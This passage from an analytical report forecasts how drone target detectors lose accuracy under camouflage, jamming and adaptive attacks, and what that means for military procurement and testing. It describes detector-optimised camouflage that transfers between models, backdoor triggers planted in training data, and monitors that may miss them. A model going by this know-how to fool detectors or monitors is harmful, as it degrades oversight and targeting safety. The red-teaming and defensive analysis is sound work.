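| Test photographs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
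| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Camouflage lowered the detector's mAP by 29.8 points, and retraining recovered 13.1 of them, or 44%, without lowering the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. The combined camouflage score is not an average of the three rows below it, because mAP is calculated by ranking all the predicted boxes together and the multispectral photographs cover only four vehicle types. The limited range of vehicles also makes the small loss under multispectral camouflage hard to compare with the other losses. The photographs can't show how well multispectral camouflage hides heat.

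RAND had argued that ordinary camouflage was a better choice than computed patterns, and in this test foliage and nets, applied without any knowledge of the model, sharply reduced accuracy. But Stein and colleagues mostly used close-up photographs taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to see and the hard part was naming its type. A detector that calls a howitzer a tank loses points in this test but would still give a drone a target, so our planner's loss could be smaller than 30 points. It could also be larger, because the same net might hide the vehicle completely from 800 metres away.

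The results may also slightly overstate the benefit of retraining. The researchers tried several mixtures of real and edited images and highlighted the one that did best on the camouflaged test photographs, whereas an army would have to choose a mixture before seeing the new camouflage in use. But they also picked the version of each detector that scored best on plain vehicles, which may have put the retrained detectors at a disadvantage.

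### Whether each new pattern starts the cycle again

Stein and colleagues improved their detector considerably without training it on any real photographs of camouflage. With a written description and an image editor, a developer could probably produce images of striped trucks on the day the first picture appears. Gathering the thousands of images in Humphreys's estimate may therefore take less time than it would if soldiers had to photograph painted trucks.

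Training on edited images worked less well for camouflage that the image editor had not learned to draw. Both editors tested drew foliage and nets convincingly but got the multispectral covering wrong, and the detector's score on it fell. After the researchers adjusted one editor with 14 real examples, the score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when edited images made up half of the training data. That larger share of edited images lowered the score on all camouflage from 67.5 to 64.9. An army that specialises its detector in the newest pattern may therefore lose some accuracy on older ones, which the other side can use again.

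In the same study, training a detector on photographs with plain black bars across them raised its overall score under camouflage from 56.8 to 62.6, even though the bars don't resemble any camouflage. Hiding parts of a vehicle during training seems to teach the detector to rely on whatever is still visible, so some of the benefit should carry over to patterns nobody has used yet. That weakens the idea that Russia can erase Ukraine's progress by repainting its trucks. However, nobody has published a test with a series of new patterns, and unlike stripes, foliage and nets mostly cover a vehicle's outline.

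The experiment covers only retraining, which is one part of the time it takes to fix a model. An army would also have to check that the new model does not mark civilian lorries as targets.

### Camouflage designed with a detector's help

An army could go further and design its paint by computer. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, with funding from the US Army's research laboratory. They edited aerial photographs of civilian cars in New Zealand so that the cars resembled either their immediate surroundings or something common in that kind of scene. In some tests, they also used a detector to make the camouflage more effective.

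The table shows the average precision, out of 100, of two detectors. A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps the car enough. The last two rows average the scores for the two styles of camouflage.

| What the designer had | ViTDet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage applied | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| No detector, car resembles its surroundings | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| No detector, car resembles a common feature of the scene | 52.9 | 77.2 |
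| The other detector | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| The target detector itself | 12.4 | 22.9 |

Camouflage designed without access to a detector lowered accuracy by 6 to 45 points. The loss was at least 64 points when the designers could test on any detector, even one other than the target. Faster R-CNN did worse against camouflage designed on the other detector than against camouflage designed on itself. Keeping a model secret would therefore protect it very little, unlike in the road-sign tests on commercial cars.

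This was easier than painting a real truck, partly because the two detectors had probably learned from the same aerial pictures and the computer redesigned each car to suit its own photograph. A truck can't be repainted each time its surroundings change, but when the researchers pasted ten vehicles with scene-based camouflage into other backgrounds, with different weather and seasons, average precision still fell from 99.5 to 38.2. Their physical test consisted of 15 images projected onto small printed models in a nearly dark room. All 15 vehicles escaped detection, but the detector had to be at least 81% confident to count a vehicle in one set of pictures and 95% in the other, so some might have been detected at a lower threshold.

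Fang and colleagues did not retrain the detectors, but they tried smoothing the pictures before detection, which recovered a small part of the lost accuracy. On a set of ground-level photographs, camouflage cut ViTDet's score from 91 to between 12 and 19, and smoothing raised it to at most 36.

The optimised patterns in the German study of clothing also worked on related detectors, but changing the colours largely cancelled the effect. Mud, dust and fading would change the colours on a truck, so a computed pattern may stop working before anyone retrains the model. Hand-painted stripes are cruder but probably depend less on exact shades.

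### The Excalibur shell

Reports give more precise figures for the decline of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that has no perception model and steers to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but 6% did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The Washington Post reported a similar but slower fall that May, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments that the hit rate had dropped below 10% over a period of months.

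Patt gave only the starting and final hit rates, so the share of shells that hit over the whole six weeks is unknown. If Ukraine fired the same number each week, 38% would have hit if the rate fell steadily, 17% if it dropped all at once after the first week, and 59% if it dropped all at once after the fifth. A buyer would need the weekly figures to decide how many shells to order.

The shell's decline shows how fast an opponent can defeat a guided weapon after finding a method that works. Signals from navigation satellites are very faint at ground level, so a jammer can drown them out. One jammer affects every shell that flies through its area, so Russia did not have to know what a shell was aimed at. Ukraine could not have restored the hit rate by collecting pictures and retraining, because the shell had lost its satellite signal and did not use image recognition.

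Camouflage spreads one vehicle at a time. If the other side has covered a share $s$ of its trucks, and a detector finds a share $a_0$ of plain trucks and $a_1$ of covered ones, it finds

$$a=(1-s)\,a_0+s\,a_1$$

of all trucks. In the earlier example, our planner's detector found 80% of trucks without nets and 40% with them. With nets on a quarter of the trucks, it would find 70%, and it could not fall to 40% until every truck had one. A drop as steep as Excalibur's would take either a rapid supply of nets or camouflage that hides a truck almost completely. Jamming can still matter to a drone that depends on a radio link or satellite navigation, which is one reason armies want drones that recognise targets on their own.

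## Building a forecast from the cases

Most of the cases so far lack either dates or counts. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024) gives dates but no count of shells for its Excalibur figures, and the counts from the Dutch camouflage experiment have no dates. The table leaves out the CIFAR-10 contest because a record score can't fall.

| Case | Cause | Attacker's access | Drop | Time taken | Restored? | Measurement |
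|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet rebuilt | Slightly harder pictures | No attacker | About 12 points | Not a change over time | Newer models lose 7 to 8 | Good: 10,000 labelled pictures |
| Published defences | Adaptive attacks | White-box | For five examples, from a reported 33–80% to 0–30% | Two years at most | Rarely | Good, but experts chose many of the targets |
| Road signs, cars on sale | Stickers and posters | Transfer only | Total in 2 of 30 combinations, none in 28 | About two hours of tests per car | Not tested | Fair: three runs each |
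| Lidar at 60 km/h | False returns | None to the detector | Pedestrian hidden at least 96% of the time down to 20 m | Immediate | Partly, by pulse fingerprints | Fair: closed road |
| Air Force missile detector | New sensor and angle | No attacker | To about 25% from an unknown start | Immediate | Not reported | Poor: one general's remark |
| Maven in snow | Weather | No attacker | About 60% to 30% | As fast as the weather | Not reported | Poor: no sample sizes |
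| Maven in the Philippines | New region | No attacker | 70% to 30% | Immediate | Not reported | Poor: reviews of a book |
| Vehicles in photographs | Foliage, nets, covers | None | mAP from 86.6 to 56.8 | Not measured | 44% of the loss | Good, but mostly close-ups |
| Striped trucks | Paint | None known | Unknown | Up to three months | Unknown | Photographs only |
| Excalibur shell | Jamming | None needed | 70% to 6% | Six weeks, or a few months | No | Poor: no counts |

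No case has good measurements of both how far a model's accuracy fell and how fast. Researchers measured the size of the drop in laboratories, where they chose when to attack. The speeds come mainly from the war in Ukraine, where neither army publishes its models' accuracy. The planner therefore has to take the size of the drop from one set of cases and the timing from another, and much of the timing evidence concerns radios and shells rather than perception models.

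Large drops in accuracy often happened without any access to the model. Snow, foliage, jamming and false lidar returns all work even if the opponent has never seen the system's software. Access matters more for computed patterns, most of which failed on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

Some of the worst drops came from differences the developers could have listed beforehand, such as the new sensor and angle in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. In the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*, people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of the dusty yellow ground in the Afghan images. The developers could have used such a list to predict a drop in both cases, but not its size.

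Recovery varied too much across the cases to support a single rate. Retraining restored nearly all of the accuracy lost to radar reflectors in the RAND case and less than half of that lost to camouflage in the Dutch case, and it could not help Excalibur. Clean accuracy doesn't predict every kind of drop either. Miller and colleagues found a linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy for many ordinary shifts, but it doesn't extend to deliberate attacks.

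### A countermeasure and a fix

A simple model can combine the size of a drop with its timing. All the numbers in it are invented. A detector finds 85% of trucks. The opponent then covers 60% of its trucks with something that cuts the detector's accuracy on them to 10%, and leaves the rest as they were. Overall accuracy becomes

$$0.4\times 0.85+0.6\times 0.10=0.40.$$

Suppose each countermeasure takes 6 weeks to spread, and the developers then take 10 weeks to get a working fix into the field. Over the whole 16-week cycle, the detector finds on average

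$$\frac{6\times 0.85+10\times 0.40}{16}\approx 57\%$$

of the trucks. If the fix takes 2 weeks instead of 10, the cycle lasts 8 weeks and the average rises to about 74%.

Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ again be the accuracy on plain and covered trucks, and $s$ the share covered. With $T_c$ for the time to countermeasure and $T_f$ for the time to fix, the average loss is

$$s\,(a_0-a_1)\,\frac{T_f}{T_c+T_f}.$$

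In words, this is the share of trucks covered, times the accuracy lost on each of them, times the share of the cycle spent without a fix. The average depends on the ratio of the fix time to the spread time, not on how long each one is. Halving the fix time to 5 weeks or doubling the spread time to 12 weeks gives the same average accuracy, about 65%. If both sides become twice as fast, the average stays at 57%. Reports that the war in Ukraine is speeding up therefore don't imply lower accuracy unless countermeasures are speeding up more than fixes.

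Some field evidence suggests that fast fixes matter. Patt told Congress that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones reach about 50% efficiency, while units that wait for a company to do it struggle to reach 20%. He didn't define efficiency, and units with their own programmers may also be better trained or equipped.

### What the model assumes

In the model, accuracy stays at 85% for six weeks and then drops to 40% overnight. If the opponent instead covers its trucks at a steady rate over the six weeks, accuracy averages 62.5% in that period, and the average for the whole cycle falls from 57% to 48%. With the 2-week fix, the cycle average falls from 74% to 57%. Assuming a sudden drop may therefore overstate the benefit of a fast fix.

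The model also assumes that the developers start work only once the countermeasure has spread. If they notice the first nets in week 2 and still need ten weeks, the fix arrives in week 12. With a sudden drop in week 6, the average is about 63%.

Full recovery is the most optimistic assumption. Suppose each fix restores only part of the loss, and the next countermeasure again hits 60% of trucks and leaves 10% accuracy on them. With the 44% recovery from the Dutch experiment, the first fix brings accuracy from 40% back to only 60%, and the second countermeasure then takes it to 30%. These are the averages for each 16-week cycle:

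| Share of each loss recovered | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 80% | 57% | 51% | 46% |
| 44% | 57% | 41% | 31% |

A fast fix that recovers only part of the lost accuracy can eventually do worse than a slow fix that recovers all of it. With a 2-week fix that recovers 80% of each loss, accuracy averages 74% in the first cycle but only 53% in the fourth.

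The losses may not build up this way. If the opponent replaces the old cover with a new one, the old cover no longer causes any loss, and later training may correct errors that earlier training missed. The losses build up more easily if the opponent can use several covers at once.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

The planner knows none of these inputs exactly. A simulation draws a value for each input from a range, computes the average accuracy, repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. With only a few possible values per input, the planner can go through every combination instead. Here each input has three equally likely values, also invented:

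| Input | Good for the detector | Middle | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks to countermeasure | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Weeks to fix | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| Share of trucks covered | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on covered trucks | 70% | 40% | 10% |

If accuracy drops suddenly and then recovers fully, the median average accuracy over a cycle is 74% across the 81 combinations. The middle 90% of results, which exclude the four highest and four lowest, range from 43% to 83%.

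The 90% range for one randomly chosen day is wider, from 18% to 85%. There is a 42% chance that no unfixed countermeasure is in use, in which case the detector finds 85% of trucks, and a 19% chance that it finds fewer than half. The average is useful for ordering a year's supply of drones but not for planning an attack on a single morning.

The planner can use the same exercise to decide what to measure first. With the other inputs at their middle values, changing accuracy on covered trucks from its best value to its worst lowers the average by about 22 points. The same change lowers it by 17 points for the share covered, 15 for the time to fix and 10 for the time to countermeasure. Accuracy on covered trucks is also the easiest of the four to measure before the drone goes into service, because the planner can have nets hung on friendly trucks and fly the drone over them.

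This calculation treats the inputs as independent. An army that is quick to make nets can probably also cover more of its trucks, so the worst combinations may be more common than the calculation implies.

### Simulated attack campaigns

In *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics* (2019), Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues at the security company Symantec simulate whole campaigns, in which an attacker sends many misleading inputs over a period. They start from the scores that a model gives to inputs it gets wrong, and propose drawing from these at random to create many possible campaigns. The defender would compute the best response to each campaign in advance, store the responses in a table, and look up the one that fits when a real campaign starts.

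The system responds by reversing some of the model's decisions. For example, if files with scores between 2 and 3 are normally malicious but turn out to be mostly harmless during a campaign, the system labels files in that range harmless until the campaign ends. This is much quicker than retraining because the model does not change.

Echauz and colleagues tested the reversal on a detector of malicious files, meant for a USB scanner in industrial plants. They deliberately made it weak so that the effects would be easy to see. It misjudged 855 of 4,000 files collected in the month after training, for an accuracy of 79%. The attack then added random data to the end of files until the detector gave the wrong answer with more than 97% confidence. This produced 1,036 files. With these included, the detector misjudged 1,891 of 5,036 files, and accuracy fell to 62%. This is the same kind of mixture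 as in the truck example. Here 21% of the inputs were attacked, and the detector misjudged all of them. Reversing decisions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the researchers show this as a curve and give no single figure for accuracy afterwards.

Reversing decisions when there is no campaign lowers accuracy, from 93% to 79% in a theoretical example. The defender therefore needs to know when a campaign is under way, ideally from true labels. In computer security, these take from less than a second to several days to arrive. An army may wait longer to learn what was under a net. Reversing a drone's decisions could also turn civilian lorries into targets.

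Echauz and colleagues say that predicting when a model will fail is outside the scope of their work. Their simulations also start from known errors, and a new kind of cover may cause different ones. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) goes further and argues that nobody can predict how many attacks a classifier will face or what kind. It recommends simulating "what if" scenarios built on an explicit description of the attacker. This is a good argument for conditional forecasts, but a planner deciding how many spare drones to buy still needs an estimate of how likely the nets are.

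### A starting estimate from past cases

Several people have estimated how long new equipment works in Ukraine before the other side adapts. In written testimony, Patt estimates that a new weapon stays at peak efficiency for about two weeks and that a radio needs reprogramming after about three months. Defense One (2024) quotes him that same month as saying that radios last about three weeks and that Excalibur's decline took "a few months", compared with six weeks in his testimony. Patt credits his examples to Jack Watling of the British think tank RUSI, so they are not independent of Watling's own work.

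In the summer of 2025, the drone expert Samuel Bendett put the cycle of new drones and defences at between two weeks and three months, according to an article by the journalist David Axe for CEPA, an American think tank. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) says that new battlefield technology stayed in service for about seven months in 2022, three to four months in 2024 and four to six weeks by early 2025, but doesn't say who measured this. If the trend had continued, the figure would be under two weeks by late 2026. Bendett's range is a reason not to extend the trend that far.

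None of these estimates is about perception models. As a rough starting point, the planner can assume that a countermeasure is equally likely to spread in any week. If half of all countermeasures spread within $m$ weeks, the chance that one has spread by week $t$ is

$$1-2^{-t/m}.$$

If $m$ is between 2 and 13 weeks, the chance is 19% to 75% after four weeks and at least 75% after six months. Disagreement about the speed of adaptation therefore affects next month's forecast much more than the planner's six-month forecast.

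Data on how long fixes take is even harder to find. Axe writes that thick fog hid Russian vehicles from Ukraine's daylight cameras from October 2025 until Ukraine fitted thermal cameras to many of its drones. Russian advances peaked at about 27 square miles a day in early December and fell to four by the end of the year. That suggests the fix, which needed new hardware, took two to three months, but the speed of an advance depends on much more than cameras, and Axe doesn't give figures for how many vehicles the drones found.

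The planner can estimate the size of the drop from how much accuracy earlier models kept. Wild-Time's satellite models kept about 93% of their accuracy on later images, the Dutch detector kept 66% under camouflage, and Maven reportedly kept about half in snow and 43% in the Philippines. For a detector that starts at 85%, these ratios give 79%, 56%, 43% and 36%. These estimates are rough because the ratios mix different measures. The camouflage and snow cases are the most like the planner's, but Maven's reported failures may be worse than usual, so 60% might be a sensible starting point.

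### Updating with field samples

Once the drone is in use, people can check some of its results. If 43 of 50 checked detections are right, the best estimate of its accuracy is 86%, with a 95% interval from 73% to 94%. With 10,000 pictures, as Recht and colleagues note, the interval extends at most one percentage point either side of the estimate. Fifty checks are enough to distinguish a detector that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 40% of the time, but not from one that is right 75%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks.

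Fifty detections from the same few flights contain less information than fifty independent ones. If ten flights supply five detections each, and results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 detections give about as much information as 17 independent ones. The margin of error then grows from about 10 percentage points to about 17.

Checked detections also leave out the trucks that the detector missed, so measuring the share it finds takes a separate count of trucks.

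Suppose the planner starts at 60% and gives this estimate the same weight as ten checked trucks. That corresponds to a 90% range of 34% to 83%. Observers then locate 50 trucks, of which the detector found 20. The new estimate counts the starting weight as six found trucks out of ten:

$$\frac{6+20}{10+50}\approx 43\%.$$

The range narrows to between 33% and 54%. The starting estimate now makes little difference, which helps because the planner had to guess how much weight to give it.

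This method averages all the checks, so it reacts slowly to a sudden drop in accuracy. To catch one sooner, the planner can compare two explanations for the latest results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nets have spread, and the detector's accuracy is 40% if they have and 85% if they haven't. If the detector then finds five of the next ten trucks, that result is about 24 times as likely with nets as without, which raises the probability of nets to 86%. Ten trucks are too few to measure accuracy well, but they can be enough to detect a large drop. The conclusion would be weaker if something else, such as fog, could also explain the misses.

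### Scoring the forecast

For a yes-or-no question, a common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A planner who gives nets a 70% chance of spreading by June gets a penalty of 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they don't. If the true chance is $q$, the expected penalty for stating $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2,$$

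which is lowest at $p=q$. The planner therefore does best on average by stating an honest probability.

For a 90% range, the penalty can be the width of the range in points, plus 20 for each point by which the result falls outside it. This favors narrow ranges but heavily penalizes overconfidence. The planner's example range of 55% to 80% has a penalty of 25 if the detector finds 70% of trucks, and 125 if it finds 50%. A range of 40% to 85% has a penalty of 45 in both cases.

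A penalty is hard to interpret without a baseline. One simple baseline is to predict that accuracy will stay at its level on delivery, and another is to apply the average drop from past cases. A complicated model isn't worth using unless it beats both.

Measurement error also affects the score. If the detector's true detection rate for trucks is 60%, a sample of 50 trucks will show a rate between 46% and 74% about 95% of the time. A forecast of 55% to 65% could therefore contain the true rate and still lose points because the measured rate falls outside it. The planner should either widen the range to allow for sampling error or ask for a larger sample.

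It takes a long time to find out whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow. Twelve monthly forecasts with well-calibrated 90% ranges will miss at least three times in about 11% of years, so three misses are weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow. Four or more misses would happen by chance in only about 3% of years. Adding forecasts for other drones helps less than their number suggests, because the same snowfall or new net can make them all wrong at once.

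### An opponent who reacts

The usual methods for tracking changing data treat the changes as independent of the model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that attacks depend on the classifier in use because they are designed to evade it. The record of how version 3 of a detector lost accuracy therefore reflects attacks on version 3, and a redesigned version 4 may fail in different ways and at a different rate.

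In the simple model, the opponent takes six weeks to spread a new cover, however fast the developers work. A real opponent could keep a second pattern in storage and bring it out when the first stops working. If the switch takes one week, a detector that developers fix in two weeks averages 55% instead of 74%, and nearly all the benefit of the faster fix is lost.

A forecast can also help cause the loss of accuracy it predicts. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* names the letter Z on Russian vehicles as an obvious cue for a detector. If crews saw a leaked forecast that accuracy would collapse without the Z, they could paint over the letter within hours.

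A forecast can look wrong because developers acted on it. If they read that nets will halve accuracy and train the detector on netted trucks, the nets may never work. The planner can avoid this problem by making separate forecasts with and without retraining. The planner can later check the forecast without retraining by running the old detector on the same recorded video, although an opponent facing the old detector might have behaved differently.

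### Strikes that leave no record

Even a well-written forecast can be scored wrongly if failed strikes are missing from the data. Suppose 100 drones attack and 60 send back video of their last seconds, of which 48 hit a truck. The success rate among the recorded strikes is 80%, but the rate for all 100 is 48% if the other 40 missed and 88% if they hit. The missing strikes are more likely to be failures if the jamming that cut the video also disrupted the attack. But in that case the detector may have worked perfectly, so a drop in hits is weak evidence of a perception problem unless someone also records why each strike failed.

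A count can also include cases that never tested the system. RUSI's *Iskander* finds that Ukraine intercepted no missiles in 273 of 345 Russian ballistic missile attacks. Ukraine had only six Patriot air defence batteries, and many of the missiles may have hit places that no battery protected. When RUSI counts only places known to have a launcher, a decline is still visible, but the share of missiles intercepted jumps from month to month between nearly all and none. A similar correction for the drone would leave out flights over roads without trucks, which requires knowing where the trucks were.

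Weapons that fail badly also drop out of the record. Ukraine's military gave up on Excalibur in 2023, according to the Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. After that, nobody could measure whether a later fix would have worked. If commanders likewise ground each drone model as soon as it stops finding trucks, the average accuracy of the models still in use will look steady however quickly the others failed.

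## Using forecasts in military procurement and planning

Several military decisions, such as when to ground a drone model, depend on how accurate a detector will be. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report for the think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict this. Individual programmes sometimes measure accuracy very well, she writes, but she found no sign of measures that would inform decisions across the department. Such measures may exist but be classified.

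### The field, the command centre and the wargame

Kuntz separates three settings in which people need to know how accurate a model is. One is the field, where a soldier needs to know whether the model works on this target today. Kuntz's later CSIS article, *Help Wanted*, gives the example of a model that recognises Russian tanks very well. That model would be the wrong tool if an ally in the same operation also used Russian tanks, and its accuracy score would not reveal the problem.

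Leaders in the command centre approve using a model before they know the exact conditions it will face. Kuntz imagines a model that learned to find Russian army camps from pictures of winter exercises, when the trees were bare. The invasion comes in spring, when the tanks are under leaves and better camouflage. The leaders would need a prediction of the model's accuracy in conditions that the training pictures do not cover.

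In a wargame, officers try out new tactics against a simulated opponent. They have to model how the opponent would respond to the detector, which Kuntz considers difficult for a technology whose effects people understand poorly. To do this, our planner has to decide when the opposing players get nets and how well the nets work.

Kuntz would require different levels of accuracy for different uses. Software that searches stored video for possible roadside bombs could be allowed to make more mistakes, because analysts have time to check what it finds. For sensitive uses such as choosing targets, she wants the defence secretary to approve each model in the rules of engagement for a particular operation.

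A forecast could inform at least six decisions, and each needs a different number:

| Decision | What the forecast has to supply |
|---|---|
| Whether to buy | Average accuracy over the period of use, compared with the alternatives |
| What accuracy to require | Accuracy under stated conditions and attacks |
| How fast the supplier must deliver fixes | Time to countermeasure, and accuracy lost until the fix |
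| Who owns the data and may retrain | Time to fix with and without the supplier |
| What to hold in reserve | Accuracy on a bad day, and the chance of one |
| When to withdraw the model | Present accuracy, and the level at which another weapon does better |

### Choosing a detector and testing it

The detector in the earlier worked example found 85% of trucks at delivery but averaged 57%, because each fix took ten weeks. Suppose a rival detector finds 75% of uncovered trucks, but its supplier delivers fixes in two weeks. With everything else the same, it averages 65%. If a drone hits every truck it finds, destroying 100 trucks takes about 176 drones with the first detector and 153 with the second. The second is the better buy even if each drone costs up to 15% more, but a buyer who compared only accuracy at delivery would choose the first.

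A contract that requires a minimum accuracy has to be as specific as a forecast, or the supplier could test only on uncovered trucks in good light. A sensible contract would set separate accuracy levels for uncovered trucks, trucks camouflaged with nets and paint, and an adaptive attack by outsiders who have a copy of the model.

Testing on more trucks also makes a wrong result less likely. With 50 trucks, a detector whose true detection rate is 85% has a 12% chance of failing an 80% requirement, and one whose true rate is 75% has a 26% chance of passing. With 200 trucks, these chances fall to about 2% and 6%.

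*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that programme offices keep revising their accuracy measures with testers and users. It also suggests giving testers and contractors common simulation tools, possibly with shared threat models. With shared threat models, suppliers would face the same simulated opponent, which would make their results easier to compare. The study also recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose how they designed a system, so that testers do not overlook AI components.

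### Deadlines for fixes and the right to retrain

The simple model of countermeasures and fixes can also give a deadline for the contract. Let $D$ be the accuracy lost while a countermeasure works and $L$ the average loss that the buyer will accept. If countermeasures take a time $T_c$ to spread, the time to fix has to satisfy

$$T_f\le T_c\,\frac{L}{D-L}.$$

In the example, accuracy falls by 45 points and countermeasures take six weeks to spread. To keep average accuracy at 75%, ten points below the level at delivery, the buyer needs fixes within 12 days. If an average of 65% is acceptable, fixes can take nearly five weeks. If countermeasures spread twice as fast, both deadlines halve, so a fixed deadline may become too long during a multi-year contract.

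Testing uses up part of this time. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a weapon to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. If the new tests take a week, the developers have five of the 12 days left to notice the nets, collect images, retrain the model and distribute it. The buyer can shorten the tests by preparing them in advance, with stored footage of civilian vehicles and every earlier kind of camouflage. These tests would also catch a fix that lowers accuracy on older camouflage, as one of the Dutch fixes did.

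Faster fixes may require someone other than the supplier to retrain the model, as some Ukrainian units reportedly do. The Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) requires programme managers to obtain interfaces and documents that let other companies connect their software without the main contractor's help. That makes it easier to replace a whole detector, but to retrain the existing one, the buyer would also want its weights, its training images and permission to change it.

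Ownership of new footage matters as much, because a rival company cannot train a replacement model on trucks covered with netting if only the first supplier has pictures of them. k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast*, a summary of a review of 13 government AI purchases, lists data rights and continuous evaluation among six recurring problems. But wider access adds risk, because the enemy might obtain any additional readable copy of the weights.

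### Reserves and withdrawal

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many weapons a force should hold in reserve. Suppose a commander has to destroy 20 trucks in one morning, and there is a 20% chance that all of them are under nets. The detector finds 85% of plain trucks and 40% of netted ones, so its average accuracy is 76%, and a planner using that average would send 27 drones. If the trucks are netted, those drones will destroy only about 11 of them. The commander would need about 50 drones to destroy all 20, or another weapon that nets do not affect.

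Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends that NATO keep backup systems for passing on information and rehearse using them. The same reasoning applies to weapons and sensors, but a second drone with a thermal camera adds little if its detector was trained on the same images and fails on targets under the same nets.

When to withdraw a detector depends on what would replace it. If an artillery shot costs twice as much as a drone and hits 70% of the time, each destroyed truck costs about 2.9 times the price of a drone. If each drone succeeds with probability $p$, destroying a truck takes an average of $1/p$ drones, so artillery becomes cheaper once $p$ falls below 35%. A commander may have to withdraw the drone well before that if it starts to mistake civilian vehicles for trucks. After withdrawal, a few unarmed flights over known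 vehicles would show whether a later fix works.

### What testing bodies ask for

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a chapter in a 2023 National Academies study for the US Air Force, recommends red teams, which attack a system on the owner's behalf before an enemy does. The Air Force would then train its models against the weaknesses they find and test the result. Tests in realistic conditions can also show when a model needs retraining on new data.

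Such tests miss some weaknesses. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model works normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular mark on a truck. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so the National Academies recommend monitoring the model for falling performance during use, and making it fail on purpose to check whether the monitor detects the failure. Like the monitors that Almansour and Tonguz tested, such a monitor might not raise an alarm when little of the footage changes, for example when only a few trucks carry the trigger.

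A buyer cannot determine from any of this how accurate a model needs to be. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares image models with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to set tolerable failure rates for critical equipment. For equipment that people use only occasionally, one common standard allows about one failure in ten uses at level 1 and about one in 10,000 at level 4. A detector that misses 15% of trucks fails too often to meet level 1.

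A system in constant use must be far more accurate. If it examines ten images per second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. To fail at most once in 1,000 hours, the least strict aviation safety level with a set failure rate, it would have to be right 99.999997% of the time. Lohn's aviation examples place weapons targeting at this level or at a stricter one that allows at most one failure in 100,000 hours.

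The comparison is too harsh, because the levels apply to a whole system, which can be more reliable than its parts. If two detectors each miss 15% of trucks and their misses are independent, both will miss the same truck only about 2% of the time, which satisfies level 1. The levels are also more relevant to attacks on the wrong vehicle, because a missed truck usually means a failed mission rather than an accident.

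Lohn also found that accuracy fell gradually as pictures became less like the training data. The gradual decline helps planners forecast how accurate a model will be in different weather or new places, because they can interpolate between tested conditions, but it doesn't help much with forecasts of deliberate attacks.

### Programmes that could supply the data

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its GARD programme around 2020 to develop defences against deceptive inputs and better ways to test those defences. GARD's public products include a test bed called Armory, photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes, and a course on breaking defences. Carlini and colleagues later tested AI agents that broke most of the course's exercises.

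HEART, the test library mentioned earlier, builds on another toolbox from GARD. Its documentation recommends separate measures for objects that an attack makes disappear, appear or change label. These distinctions are useful to a buyer because overlooking a truck wastes a drone, while mistaking a bus for a truck may kill the bus's passengers. But a software library mostly measures attacks that its users already know how to simulate, and it cannot predict when an opponent will start using them.

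DARPA's SABER programme, which began in 2025, addresses the planner's problem more directly. It aims to build a red team that attacks AI-equipped ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises, using methods such as physical patches, electronic warfare and data tampering. If the teams record how long each attack takes to develop and how many targets the system misses, they could provide both the timing and the size of a drop in accuracy, which the public cases lack.

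### The Pentagon's position in late 2026

Directive 3000.09 makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for judging whether autonomous weapons under the office's oversight have met testing standards in realistic conditions, including enemy action. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to that office, which he expected to save $300 million a year and get weapons fielded faster. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts (106 of them filled) to 30.

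GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, finds that the changes streamlined some work but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Its figures add up to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, so the office has regained some staff. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon cancelled or merged some of them. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route in February 2026. The office could easily miss a drone bought by that route.

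The remaining staff told GAO that some of them now oversee kinds of weapons they know little about, which makes it more likely that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults. Breaking Defense names electronic warfare as one of the gaps. These staff work in an office that shrank, and they describe a risk rather than count failures. But GAO also describes a two-month disruption in the office's access to test data, and asks whether the Pentagon needs its own data store instead of one run by a contractor. Without past test results, a forecaster cannot calculate how much accuracy earlier detectors lost.

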